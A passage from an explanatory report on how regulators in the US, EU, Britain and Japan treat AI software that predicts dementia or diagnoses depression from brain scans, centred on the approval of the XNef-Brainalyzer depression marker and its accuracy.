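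FDA accepted the shortfall for two reasons. Patients who get a falsely reassuring score from BrainSee already have a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, so their doctors are likely to keep seeing them. Darmiyan had also tuned the algorithm to avoid false positives, which could lead to distress and unnecessary treatment, even though this meant missing more cases. The first reason holds only if doctors continue follow-up after a reassuring score, and FDA listed false reassurance among the risks.

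A larger uncertainty comes from patients who are not in the table. Darmiyan left out 209 of the 407 eligible patients, more than half, because their outcome was unknown. Most of them had not completed five years of follow-up because they joined late, withdrew, missed visits or lost contact.

The absence of these patients probably made dementia look more common. If a patient developed dementia after two years, researchers could classify that patient immediately, but they needed five full years to classify someone who did not develop it. In the analysed group, 60 percent developed dementia. If none of the missing patients did, the share among all 407 would be 29 percent. At that share, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall from 97 to 89 percent, and the share of negative results that were correct would rise from 71 to 90 percent. Sensitivity and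 specificity would also change if the missing patients were harder to classify, which is possible.

Nearly 90 percent of the analysed patients were white. Only seven were Black and seven were Asian, far too few to measure accuracy in either group. FDA responded by requiring a study of BrainSee once it was on sale. The study must include more patients from racial and ethnic minorities, people with less education or other illnesses, and patients treated outside specialist centres. Darmiyan must also record what happens to patients who receive wrong predictions. This arrangement gets a test to patients sooner, but those in under-represented groups may receive scores before anyone knows how accurate the scores are for them.

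The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the scan improved predictions beyond the cognitive scores that BrainSee also uses. A doctor with only those scores, the patient's age and an ordinary examination might have made many of the same predictions. The FDA also did not require evidence that doctors predict better with the software or that patients benefit.

FDA did want to know whether doctors could use the software. Fifteen clinicians from neurology, geriatrics, psychiatry, family practice and internal medicine worked through realistic cases, entering data and interpreting the results. Most completed all eight critical tasks, but users misunderstood the output or the software's purpose three times. Three errors are not many, but these clinicians were trained to care for people with cognitive impairment and knew they were being observed, so doctors in a busy clinic could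 well make more.

Innolitics lists BrainSee as the only device in its category. A company with a connectome model that predicts dementia could try to use BrainSee as a predicate, because the category covers software that combines several sources of clinical data.

### Do any of the special controls require an explanation?

A company has to meet FDA's special controls to sell its product, so they are a better guide to what FDA demands than its general statements about transparency. The table compares the controls for NEBA's category, autism aids and BrainSee's category.

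| Requirement | EEG aids for psychiatric assessment | Autism diagnosis aids | Software predicting cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of clinical accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of repeatability or reproducibility | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Detailed description of the algorithm for FDA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usability assessment | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Test data independent of training data | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
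| Summary of clinical testing in the labelling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for an individual patient's result | No | No | No |

None of them requires the software to tell a doctor why a particular patient received a particular result.

According to eCFR, the labelling for an autism aid must include information to help clinicians interpret every output, and must describe how the company chose its cut-offs. BrainSee's controls require labelling that explains the output to patients and warns doctors about the risks of misreading it. These rules come close to requiring an explanation of each patient's result, but a company can satisfy them by explaining what a score of 63 means in general, how often such scores are wrong and what to do near the cut-off. It doesn't have to say whether a small hippocampus or a poor memory test raised a particular patient's score.

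FDA is stricter about what companies keep secret from the agency itself. The EEG category requires a detailed description of "any proprietary algorithm(s)", and the other two also require technical descriptions. A company can withhold its model's weights from hospitals and competitors, but it cannot hide how its software works from FDA. However, the controls do not require the algorithm to be simple enough for a person to calculate its output by hand.

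This approach is close to Alex John London's argument for requiring proof of accuracy rather than explanation. But none of these controls requires a trial of patient outcomes, the kind of evidence that supports lithium, or requires a company to show that doctors can spot the software's mistakes. A usability test can show that psychiatrists understand what a score means without showing whether they would overrule a wrong one.

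The FDA could ask for more from a depression classifier, because it writes new special controls when it creates a category, and the three in the table are only precedents. No rule in these categories forbids an opaque model, but opacity may make review harder and slower. If reviewers suspected that a classifier was detecting head movement or medication, a company could investigate more easily with a model that uses 25 known connections than with a large neural network.

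### Measuring the brain without making a diagnosis

A company can reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less for its product. On June 12, for example, the FDA cleared EEG software from the Canadian company VoxNeuro that, according to the company's summary, "does not provide a diagnosis or clinical interpretation" (FDA, 2026). The software compares a patient's brain activity during five standard tasks or conditions with a database of 544 healthy adults in three age groups.

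Because the software makes no diagnosis, VoxNeuro's clinical testing could focus on whether it measured brain activity reliably and made sound comparisons with the database. All the participants were healthy. The company did not have to show that the measurements distinguish depression from bipolar disorder or predict which patients will recover.

A similar product for connectomes might report that Anna's insula connection is weaker than in 95 percent of healthy people her age, without mentioning depression. This would be easier to validate than a diagnosis, and a doctor could see exactly what the number measured. But her psychiatrist would have to work out what the result meant clinically, and the product could clear FDA review without helping the psychiatrist choose a treatment.

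FDA does not appear to have authorised any software that diagnoses a psychiatric disorder from functional connectivity. Checking the published regulations cannot fully confirm this, because new categories can take years to appear in them. The category FDA created for BrainSee was still missing on August 6, 2026, more than two and a half years later.

### What a depression classifier would have to show

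The precedents indicate roughly what kind of study the FDA would expect. The company would first have to choose an intended use, such as supplementing a psychiatrist's full clinical evaluation of adults who may have major depression.

The study would then need participants who match that use. BrainSee's special controls require test data that represent the patients clinics normally see and that were not used in training. For depression, those patients would include people with bipolar disorder, anxiety, grief and an underactive thyroid. NEBA's study is a reasonable model. Clinics could scan people as they arrived with low mood, and a panel could diagnose them without seeing the classifier's score. Some would have to return for a second scan so that the company could measure repeatability.

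The number of patients a study needs depends heavily on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose the FDA required the whole 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 70 percent. If the true sensitivity is 80 percent, a study needs about 125 people with depression to have an 80 percent chance of meeting that requirement. At a clinic where 30 percent of patients have depression, that means scanning about 420 people, which would be expensive but feasible.

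If the true sensitivity is 72 percent, as Yamashita and colleagues measured at external sites, the margin above 70 percent is so small that the study would need almost 4,000 people with depression and more than 13,000 patients in all. Specificity would be a bigger problem, because the same classifier reached only 61 percent and would miss a 70 percent goal however many people the company scanned. The marker that Japan approved, with a specificity of 66.7 percent, would miss it too.

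FDA does not set one minimum performance level for all devices, and it accepted BrainSee despite the bound it missed. But BrainSee had very few false positives, and its patients already had a diagnosis that justified further visits. A depression classifier with a specificity of 61 percent would produce far more false positives, and some of the people it wrongly flagged might start taking an antidepressant they don't need.

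## What European and British rules require

A company that expects trouble with the FDA could try to sell its depression classifier in Europe first. It would hire a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has licensed to assess devices, because no European agency reviews most devices before sale. With that body's certificate, the company can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the European Union.

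In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers safety and clinical evidence. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of those duties concern transparency, so the EU is the major regulator most likely to require explanations of these models' outputs.

### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

The MDR sorts medical devices into four classes, from low risk (class I) through IIa and IIb to high risk (class III). Rule 11 sets the class of diagnostic software according to the harm that could follow from a decision based on it. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

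Anna's classifier could arguably fall into class IIa, IIb or III. A falsely reassuring score might lead her psychiatrist to withhold treatment, and untreated depression can end in suicide, which points to class III. The company would probably argue for class IIa, because the psychiatrist also interviews her. EU classification guidance lists software that diagnoses depression from a symptom score as an example of class IIb, and software that uses a score from a scan would presumably belong there too. The class doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand how the model calculates its score.

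### What the notified body examines

For all three classes, a notified body audits the company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It also reviews technical documentation, though in classes IIa and IIb it may do this for only a sample of the company's devices. A company with only one product can expect the body to review it. The auditors return at least once a year.

The documentation must include a clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance for software, the company has to show that the output is associated with the medical condition, that the software calculates the output correctly and reliably, and that the results are accurate for the intended patients when the intended users run the software. Published research on depression and connectivity would help show the association, but it would help less with accuracy because most of it compared patients with healthy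 volunteers.

The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The company must justify the amount of evidence it provides and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. At the accuracy Yamashita and colleagues measured at external sites, a tool would flag more patients wrongly than correctly in a clinic where 30 percent have depression. It would be hard to persuade a careful notified body that patients benefit from such a tool. But the company would not necessarily need a trial showing that patients recover sooner, because the MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis.

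The MDR has no requirements specific to machine learning, and it doesn't require software to explain a patient's result. Companies complain more about delay. In an article for the European Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports that, according to an official evaluation, the current rules cause unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and legal uncertainty, and delay patients' access to devices.

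### When the AI Act counts a device as high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the MDR, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. A classifier in class IIa or above meets both conditions, but class I software does not. The class assigned under Rule 11 therefore also determines whether most of the AI Act's duties apply.

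*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The change doesn't help the maker of a depression classifier, because the classifier is the whole product.

The company's notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the company won't need a separate AI certificate. But notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, and a shortage of qualified ones could add to the delays.

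### Does Article 13 require an interpretable model?

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A deployer is the person or organisation using the system, here Anna's hospital. The system must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*).

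Article 13 can be read as a rule about documentation. It lists what the instructions must contain, including the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people. Features that help to explain an output must be described only "where applicable", so a company whose software has none could leave that part out. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* tends towards this reading. It presents the instructions as the main duty and explanation techniques as one of the engineering practices that can help a company to meet it.

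A stricter reading starts from the requirement that companies design the system itself to be transparent. Under this reading, a good manual can't make up for a graph neural network that nobody can follow. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this view. It gives concern about "opacity and complexity" as a reason for the rule and says that the design should let deployers understand how the system works. A company that took this view would choose the 25-connection linear model, or at least add an explanation method.

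The documentation reading fits the law better. Recitals help courts to interpret an EU law but create no duties, and Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". The July amendment also supports this reading. The types of AI it lists for notified bodies to apply to assess include generative AI and machine learning that processes images. Many of those systems are large neural networks whose calculations no person can follow, and lawmakers are unlikely to have set up a procedure for certifying them if Article 13 ruled them out.

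Even so, Article 13 could be demanding for a brain-network classifier. In its instructions, the company would have to make clear to Anna's psychiatrist that 0.63 does not mean a 63 percent chance of depression, and tell the hospital which scanners and patients the accuracy figures apply to. A list of 25 connections would not provide either piece of information. If the company has never tested the classifier on people with bipolar disorder, it would also have to say so.

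### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the circumstances, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 lists interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require every system to have them.

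Awareness is a weak standard, since a company might try to meet it with an on-screen warning. Article 14 doesn't require a test of how often psychiatrists follow wrong scores, but a notified body could reasonably ask for one.

### Article 86 does not cover Anna's diagnosis

Article 86 is the closest thing in the Act to a patient's right to an explanation. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in, and the main elements of, certain decisions that significantly affect them. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses. Anna's classifier is high-risk under Annex I, so she could not use Article 86 to ask why the hospital's software labelled her as depressed.

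Some products fall under both annexes. *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, from the Portuguese technology institute IPN, notes that Annex III may include some medical devices. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is one likely case. Annex III also covers emotion recognition from biometric data, but detecting depression seems unlikely to count, because a diagnosis describes a disorder lasting weeks or more and not what a person feels in the scanner. Annex III does cover setting health insurance premiums, so it would apply to a classifier sold to insurers for that purpose. A customer charged more because of a scan could ask for an explanation.

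Anna may have another route to an explanation, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant, fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. Anna's score might therefore be covered if her psychiatrist nearly always followed the classifier, but probably not if the psychiatrist weighed the score against the interview.

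In 2025 the court added that a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation, but that it may be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result. For Anna, that could mean telling her how far her score would have fallen if her insula connection had been as strong as the average in healthy people.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. Lawmakers postponed most high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a June vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for the amended text. The text became law on July 27. The table shows the legal position on December 5, 2026.

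| Duty or step | Date | Meaning for a depression classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MDR certificate | Applies now | The company needs one before it can sell the product |
| AI literacy | Applies now, in a weaker form since July 2026 | The company and hospital must support staff learning, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Commission decisions on overlap with the MDR | Due by August 2, 2027 | These could limit Articles 13 and 14 where the MDR protects patients equally well |
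| High-risk duties for systems in Annex III | December 2, 2027 | Relevant only for uses such as insurance pricing |
| High-risk duties for medical devices, including Articles 13 and 14 | August 2, 2028 | The notified body must check them |
| Deadline for older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | May include classifiers in public hospitals |

Lawmakers did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But the article depends on the high-risk classification, which takes effect for Annex III systems only in December 2027, so probably no one can use the right it grants before then.

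Products already on sale get a further exemption. A company that lawfully sells even one copy of its classifier before August 2, 2028, can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This discourages companies from updating their models, because retraining a classifier for new scanners could end the exemption if the retraining counts as a significant change.

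### The dispute over medical devices

Annex I of the Act has two sections, and lawmakers disagree about which should contain medical devices. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk duties directly. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and these do not include Articles 13 and 14. Section B products are still classified as high-risk, but the detailed requirements have to come from their own product laws.

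In March 2026, Parliament voted to move devices to Section B. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had supported the move in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, arguing that the MDR already requires proof of clinical validity and monitoring after sale, so a second procedure would add no meaningful safety check. Health Action International replied in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that go with it, and that copying the requirements into device law would not make up for that loss.

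Even without the AI Act, the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) would require a brain-network classifier to have a certificate and clinical evidence. These requirements address the classifier's most serious weakness, its accuracy. The AI Act adds an explicit duty concerning automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Parliament did not prevail. MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and the final amendment moved only machinery to Section B, leaving medical devices in Section A.

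The argument has since moved to a revision of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing says the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. On December 3, 2026, Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations whose members include companies that earn money from independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

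The committee's vote doesn't change the law yet, because Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text. Until they do, a company that plans to launch a classifier in late 2028 can't know whether Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it directly.

### Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, is based on the older EU rules that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices in both.

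Under the 2002 regulations, much diagnostic software falls in class I, where the company itself declares that its product meets the rules. Anna's classifier might be in class IIa if it counts as giving a direct diagnosis, and an independent approved body would then have to assess it. The MHRA plans to put more software in higher classes. Since June 2025, companies have also had stricter duties to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents, which could help reveal a classifier that fails on a new scanner.

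A device with a CE mark may not need a British assessment. Under transitional rules, Great Britain accepts MDR-compliant devices until June 30, 2030. In July 2025 the MHRA announced plans to consult on accepting them indefinitely, and to create a faster route for some devices already authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia. A decision by a notified body or the FDA could therefore matter more to a British hospital than British law does.

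The MHRA's programme for reforming the regulation of software and AI included Project Glass Box, a plan for guidance on how far people can interpret AI devices and how this affects safety. In 2024 the MHRA published non-binding transparency principles with the FDA and Health Canada. These call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, but about its logic only "when available", so a model whose logic nobody can state could still meet them.

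The MHRA also chose explainability as one of the problems to study in AI Airlock, a programme that lets companies test difficult regulatory questions under its supervision. The pilot began in 2024 and included software for lung disease and for drafting radiology reports, but no brain-network classifier. The programme does not appear to have produced an explainability standard that such a classifier would have to meet. Even a good result for drafted reports, which a clinician can compare with the scan, might not apply to a connectome.

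### What public registers can show

No product that diagnoses a psychiatric disorder from functional connectivity appears to hold a European or British certificate, but the public registers aren't enough to confirm this. Companies and notified bodies have had to enter new devices and certificates in EUDAMED, the EU's database, since May 28, 2026, though older products have longer deadlines. Each entry includes the product's name, maker, risk class and general category, but not necessarily whether the software uses resting-state fMRI or a connectome. The MHRA's public register lists only makers and broad types of device.

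Some products would have no certificate to find. Companies certify their own class I software, and the EU lets some of it stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2028. The MDR also allows a hospital to build a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark, if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. A university hospital could be running a brain-network classifier under that exception.

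EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, might list a certified depression test without showing how accurate it is. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the maker of a class IIb test could keep its clinical evaluation private.

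## Japan's approval of a depression marker based on brain networks

The classifier behind Anna's score has come closer to clinics than almost any other of its kind. On March 5, 2025, Japan's health ministry approved XNef-Brainalyzer, software built around the depression marker that Yamashita and colleagues published in 2020. For now the software may report only a "brain circuit index", and the company can't claim that it detects depression. The company needs a second approval, based on clinical evidence, to call the output a "depression probability".

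The marker came out of national research programmes that began in 2008, led by the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), near Kyoto. In 2017 some of the researchers founded XNef to turn the work into a product. Their model is a penalised linear model with a published list of 25 important connections, which makes it about as easy to interpret as a brain-network classifier can be. The product's difficulties therefore suggest that opacity is not the main obstacle.

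### What the 2020 results left open

The marker's developers trained it on 713 people from four sites and tested it on 521 from five others, where it was 66 percent accurate. Their main technical advance was in removing scanner differences. They used scans of nine volunteers who had travelled between the sites, and treated each connection as a sum:

connection = average + scanner effect + recruitment effect + disease effect + personal effect + noise

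The recruitment effect covers differences between the people each hospital enrols. The travelling volunteers' scans let the researchers estimate the scanner effect separately and subtract only that. If a hospital's scanner adds 0.10 to a connection's measured strength, and the people it enrols happen to be 0.05 above average for an unrecorded reason, this method subtracts 0.10 from everyone scanned there. ComBat would subtract 0.15, removing a real difference between people. Even so, the travelling-volunteer method reduced differences between sites by only about 30 percent, according to a December 2020 press release.

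The travelling volunteers had not visited the five external sites, so Yamashita and colleagues used ComBat to correct the scans from those sites. They gave it each person's diagnosis and depression questionnaire score, along with age, sex and handedness. This leaked information about the diagnoses into the test scans and may have raised the marker's accuracy. The correction significantly improved the external results, though some of that gain was probably genuine. A hospital could not correct Anna's scan this way because it would not yet know her diagnosis.

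The researchers also ran the marker on people with other disorders. It flagged as depressed 55 percent of 121 autistic people and 76 percent of 154 people with schizophrenia, slightly more than the 72 percent of people with depression it flagged at the external sites. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that schizophrenia and depression share some biology, since the patients with schizophrenia had long-standing symptoms, such as loss of motivation, that resemble depression. They may be right, but a high score would give a psychiatrist almost no help in deciding between the two diagnoses.

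The score also does not measure how depressed somebody is. Among the patients in the external data from Japan, its correlation with the questionnaire was 0.004. Across everyone in that data, the correlation was 0.32, but only because patients tend to score higher than healthy people on both. If Anna's score rose from 0.63 to 0.80, her psychiatrist could not conclude that she was getting worse.

Among the 30 patients whose questionnaire scores showed the mildest symptoms, the marker correctly labelled 21, or 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The researchers argued that the marker wasn't detecting the effects of antidepressants, because it did equally well in this group even though fewer of these patients took the drugs. But 19 of the 30 (63 percent) were on an antidepressant, compared with 124 of the other 155 (80 percent). That difference is too small to rule out an effect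 of medication, and a test on untreated patients would be much more convincing.

### A test on new scans

The external scans in the 2020 paper predated the marker. For a stricter test, the group scanned new patients at Hiroshima University after completing it. *Verification of the brain network marker of major depressive disorder* (Okada, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 43 patients with depression and 33 healthy volunteers. The marker correctly labelled 31 of the patients (a sensitivity of 72.1 percent) and 22 of the volunteers (a specificity of 66.7 percent), for an overall accuracy of 69.7 percent.

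According to *A step toward the practical application of brain network depression markers* (2023), a news report from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), the university sent the scans to ATR without the diagnoses. ATR calculated the scores, and the university compared them with its records. The marker was still accurate even though the diagnoses could not have influenced the correction this time, which is the best evidence that it detects something real.

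The test was small and took place at one university. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points for sensitivity and 16 for specificity. JST reports that the group scanned 47 patients and 39 healthy people, so ten people are missing from the published accuracy figures. The healthy volunteers had taken part in the group's earlier study, and only their scans were new. If any of them had been in the training data, the reported specificity could be too high.

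The volunteers had two scans about a year apart, and the intraclass correlation was 0.45 (interval 0.13 to 0.68). That is moderate on the usual scale but well below the 0.8 expected for clinical use.

This result is hard to reconcile with Sakai's claim that the score is at least twice as stable as a doctor's diagnosis, which appears to rest on a simulation in the 2020 paper. Yamashita and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with a true probability of depression, and doctors who perceive that probability with random error and diagnose depression when it seems to exceed 0.5. The error needed a variance of 0.0149 to reproduce the poor agreement between doctors in the DSM-5 field trials (a kappa of 0.28). The researchers then measured how much the marker's score varied in nine healthy men who had about 50 scans each, at 12 sites. Its variance was 0.0061, or 41 percent of the variance of the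 simulated doctors' error.

The simulation compares real scans of healthy men aged 24 to 32 with simulated doctors at their least consistent. Far less error would be needed to explain the kappa of 0.64 to 0.74 that the same paper reports for structured interviews. The 2023 retest allows a rougher but more direct comparison. If a cut-off splits a group in half and the scores are normally distributed, an intraclass correlation of 0.45 puts about 65 percent of people on the same side twice, which gives a kappa of 0.30, hardly better than the doctors' 0.28. The marker would probably do better in a group that included depressed patients, because the scores would be more spread out. Some of the volunteers may also have changed during the year, which would lower the correlation. But nobody has yet shown that the marker is twice as stable as doctors' diagnoses in the patients it would be used to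 diagnose.

### Approval in two stages

In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews new medical devices before the health minister decides whether to approve them. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic test normally has to show that the test helps with diagnosis. XNef used a different route, which the health ministry had opened in a notice of November 2017.

The notice covers devices that measure something in the body that might help with diagnosis but doesn't yet have an established clinical meaning. A company can apply using tests of the device's measurement performance, without a new clinical trial, if it limits its claims to what those tests support. Once doctors have used the device and the clinical evidence exists, the company can apply to widen the claims. At a PMDA symposium, Sakai described the route as approving a product "for now", with its claims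 restricted to those that need no clinical data.

Evidence of measurement performance is different from evidence of clinical significance. A thermometer measures well if it reads 38 degrees whenever the patient's temperature is 38 degrees, but whether that temperature means the patient has an infection is a question of clinical significance. For a brain marker, measurement performance would include whether the software handles scans from different manufacturers' machines correctly and gives similar results when the same person is scanned again. A marker could pass these tests and still be useless for diagnosing depression.

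XNef-Brainalyzer's official category reflects this limit. Japan classifies the product as a "program for MRI workstations" in class II, the second lowest of four risk classes. Another company, Liberworks, applied for and received the approval on XNef's behalf, and was due to transfer it to XNef.

The first stage resembles the American clearance of VoxNeuro's EEG software, which compares a patient's brain activity with a database and makes no diagnosis. In Japan, however, both the company and the regulator expect to expand the claim later. Software was added late to official policy on two-stage approval. Jiho, a Japanese publisher of pharmaceutical news, reported in December 2022 that a deregulation panel had proposed such a scheme for medical software. The ministry explained how the scheme would work in a notice dated November 16, 2023, when XNef had already been consulting PMDA for almost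 five years.

### Why the first approval took six years

The developers began consulting PMDA in December 2018. According to the press release on the marker two years later, they had held seven consultations and agreed with PMDA on how to develop it. They planned to apply for approval in fiscal 2021 and receive it in fiscal 2022. Approval came about two years later than planned.

Sakai has been unusually frank about the delay, saying that he started with no knowledge of device development. He and his colleagues were doctors and researchers, and they felt that their papers had already proved their case. When PMDA wanted evidence of measurement performance, they presented the marker's published accuracy and its clinical importance, and the discussions kept returning to the same points. For a long time, the team didn't realise that it had to write a plan for non-clinical tests and then carry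 them out. Sakai said the preliminary consultations seemed endless.

The two sides also had trouble deciding what to claim for the product. At the first stage, they could not claim that it helped diagnose depression, which was the final goal. But psychiatry had no existing brain test to copy, and it wasn't clear what measurement performance meant for a score that a model had learned from diagnoses, since there is no better instrument to check a brain circuit index against, as there is for a thermometer.

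Sakai puts only part of the blame on his own team. The notice was only a year old when the consultations started, and he found that PMDA officials differed somewhat in how they understood it. His team assumed the agency had a clear answer and kept trying to find it. He now thinks the company should have proposed its own interpretation of the route.

The software does not seem to have been the problem. AMED, the government agency that funded the project, found in an undated mid-term review (*医療研究開発革新基盤創成事業（CiCLE）中間評価結果*) that XNef had finished designing software that met the basic requirements for medical devices, and judged progress to be smooth.

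In describing the delay, Sakai doesn't mention any demand to explain how the model reaches its results. PMDA's own review would be stronger evidence, and the agency might have asked more questions about a neural network than it did about this linear model. Still, PMDA and the maker spent six years in consultation and review over what this readable model measured and what the maker could say about it.

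### How the index became a diagnosis in the news

Public descriptions of the approval were broader than the approved claim. The developers announced the approval on June 30, 2025, in ATR's *AI を活用した精神疾患の診断を補助する医療機器の薬事承認取得* (2025). The title describes the product as a device that uses AI to help diagnose psychiatric disorders. The text explains that approval as a depression marker is still to come but does not mention the brain circuit index.

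News reports made stronger claims. JAPAN Forward's *AI Breakthrough for Depression* (2025) describes a device to "objectively detect mental illnesses such as depression" with approximately 70 percent accuracy. It later explains, correctly, that the approval was the first of two steps and that the team was still gathering evidence of effectiveness. JST's *Objective depression diagnosis based on brain networks* (2025) also mentions the second step, but says that the approved software "assists in the diagnosis of depression".

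A psychiatrist who read only the headlines would think that Japan had approved a brain scan for depression. Anna might think so too, and could reasonably ask for one. Earlier coverage also contained small errors. *Development of an advanced artificial intelligence technology to find depression* (2020), an English notice from the funder, AMED, is dated December 8, 2020, but says that the developers had submitted an application in 2021.

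None of these reports mentions that the marker also flags most people with schizophrenia. Because it flags both conditions, "brain circuit index" may be a more accurate name for the score than "depression probability", as well as a more cautious one.

### What the follow-up trials can show

Sakai lists two trials meant to support the second stage. The Institute of Science Tokyo leads one, at multiple sites. The other involves Hiroshima University Hospital and seven clinics. *Examining the usefulness of the brain network marker program using fMRI* (Okada, Sakai and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, a planned comparison of 50 patients with depression and 50 healthy people. XNef pays part of the cost.

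The trial could succeed without showing that the marker is good enough to use, because its main test requires only that the AUC be significantly above 0.5, the result of guessing. With 50 people in each group, an AUC of about 0.60 would be enough. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 57 percent, which would be of little use to a psychiatrist. The researchers expect to do better, since the AUC was about 0.77 in their earlier data, and they chose the sample size on the cautious assumption that it would be 0.65.

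The trial also excludes anyone with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, a personality disorder or recent treatment for anxiety, though doctors would have to use the marker on many such people in a clinic. It compares the remaining patients with healthy members of the public, and everyone is scanned on the same Siemens machine. The researchers will choose the best cut-off from the trial's own results and report sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off, which will make both somewhat higher than they would be in new patients.

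Other parts of the trial are more informative. Some patients will have scans at the start of treatment, after six weeks and after six months, which should show whether the score falls as they recover.

The trial will also test whether the group's proposed subtypes of depression predict which of 80 patients improve on escitalopram, a common antidepressant. JST reports that about 20 percent of patients now reach remission within eight weeks, and that Sakai sees prospects of raising this to about 50 percent by matching treatments to subtypes. This part of the trial can't fully test that idea, because all 80 patients take the same drug. Another 60 patients will receive usual care, but doctors will not assign them at random.

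The researchers also plan to use the trial's scans to improve the program. The retrained program would be a different model, so it would need testing on people outside the trial.

### The position in December 2026

The developers' timetable has slipped repeatedly.

| When | What the developers planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Apply in fiscal 2021, approval in fiscal 2022 | First-stage approval in March 2025 |
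| March 2023 | Apply by the end of 2023 | First-stage approval in March 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | Apply for the second stage as early as spring 2026, insurance coverage by fiscal 2027 | No public report of an application |
| PMDA symposium | Apply for the second stage in fiscal 2026 | Still possible, because fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027 |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that XNef has applied for the second stage, that Japan's public health insurance covers the test, or that hospitals use it in routine care. The company may have applied without announcing it, and some hospitals may be using the software in research.

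The trials' main results don't appear to have been published either. The Hiroshima trial's registry entry, jRCT's *Clinical study of patients with major depressive disorder and healthy participants* (2022), contained no results when the researchers updated it on November 27, 2024.

Research on the marker continues. A Keio University notice from November 2024 describes a study with XNef, ATR and two other institutions on using the diagnostic and subtype markers to choose treatments. Another study, by Hiroshima University and XNef, was due to run from March 2026 to March 2031. It covers bipolar disorder as well as depression, which brings the research closer to what clinics need. The study's notice, 広島大学's *MRI と AI によるうつ病・双極症の客観的診断・層別化法の実用化に向けた研究*, describes a search for brain features related to treatment response in both conditions.

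There is little independent criticism of the product. The main published tests of the marker come from groups that include its developers, and no outside team seems to have tested the marker on its own patients. Criticism of the approval route is easier to find. According to a Jiho headline from December 2023, members of a regulatory panel wanted a clearer efficacy standard in the two-stage scheme for software.

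### Weighing early approval

The best argument for the first stage is that a new brain measurement needs years of use before anyone can know what it means, and a small company may not survive those years without a product. XNef had 11 full-time staff when Sakai spoke. Approval also fixes one version of the software, so hospitals can collect evidence about the same marker. Academic research on brain networks has badly lacked such evidence because almost every paper introduces a new model.

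Sakai also argues that approval gives patients earlier access, but this argument is less persuasive. If Anna's psychiatrist keeps to the approved claim, the index can't influence her diagnosis, so she gains nothing from it. A psychiatrist who lets it influence the diagnosis is using it for a purpose that the company hasn't yet shown to be sound. Patients can therefore benefit directly from the first stage only if doctors go beyond the approved claim and the marker turns out to be sound for that use.

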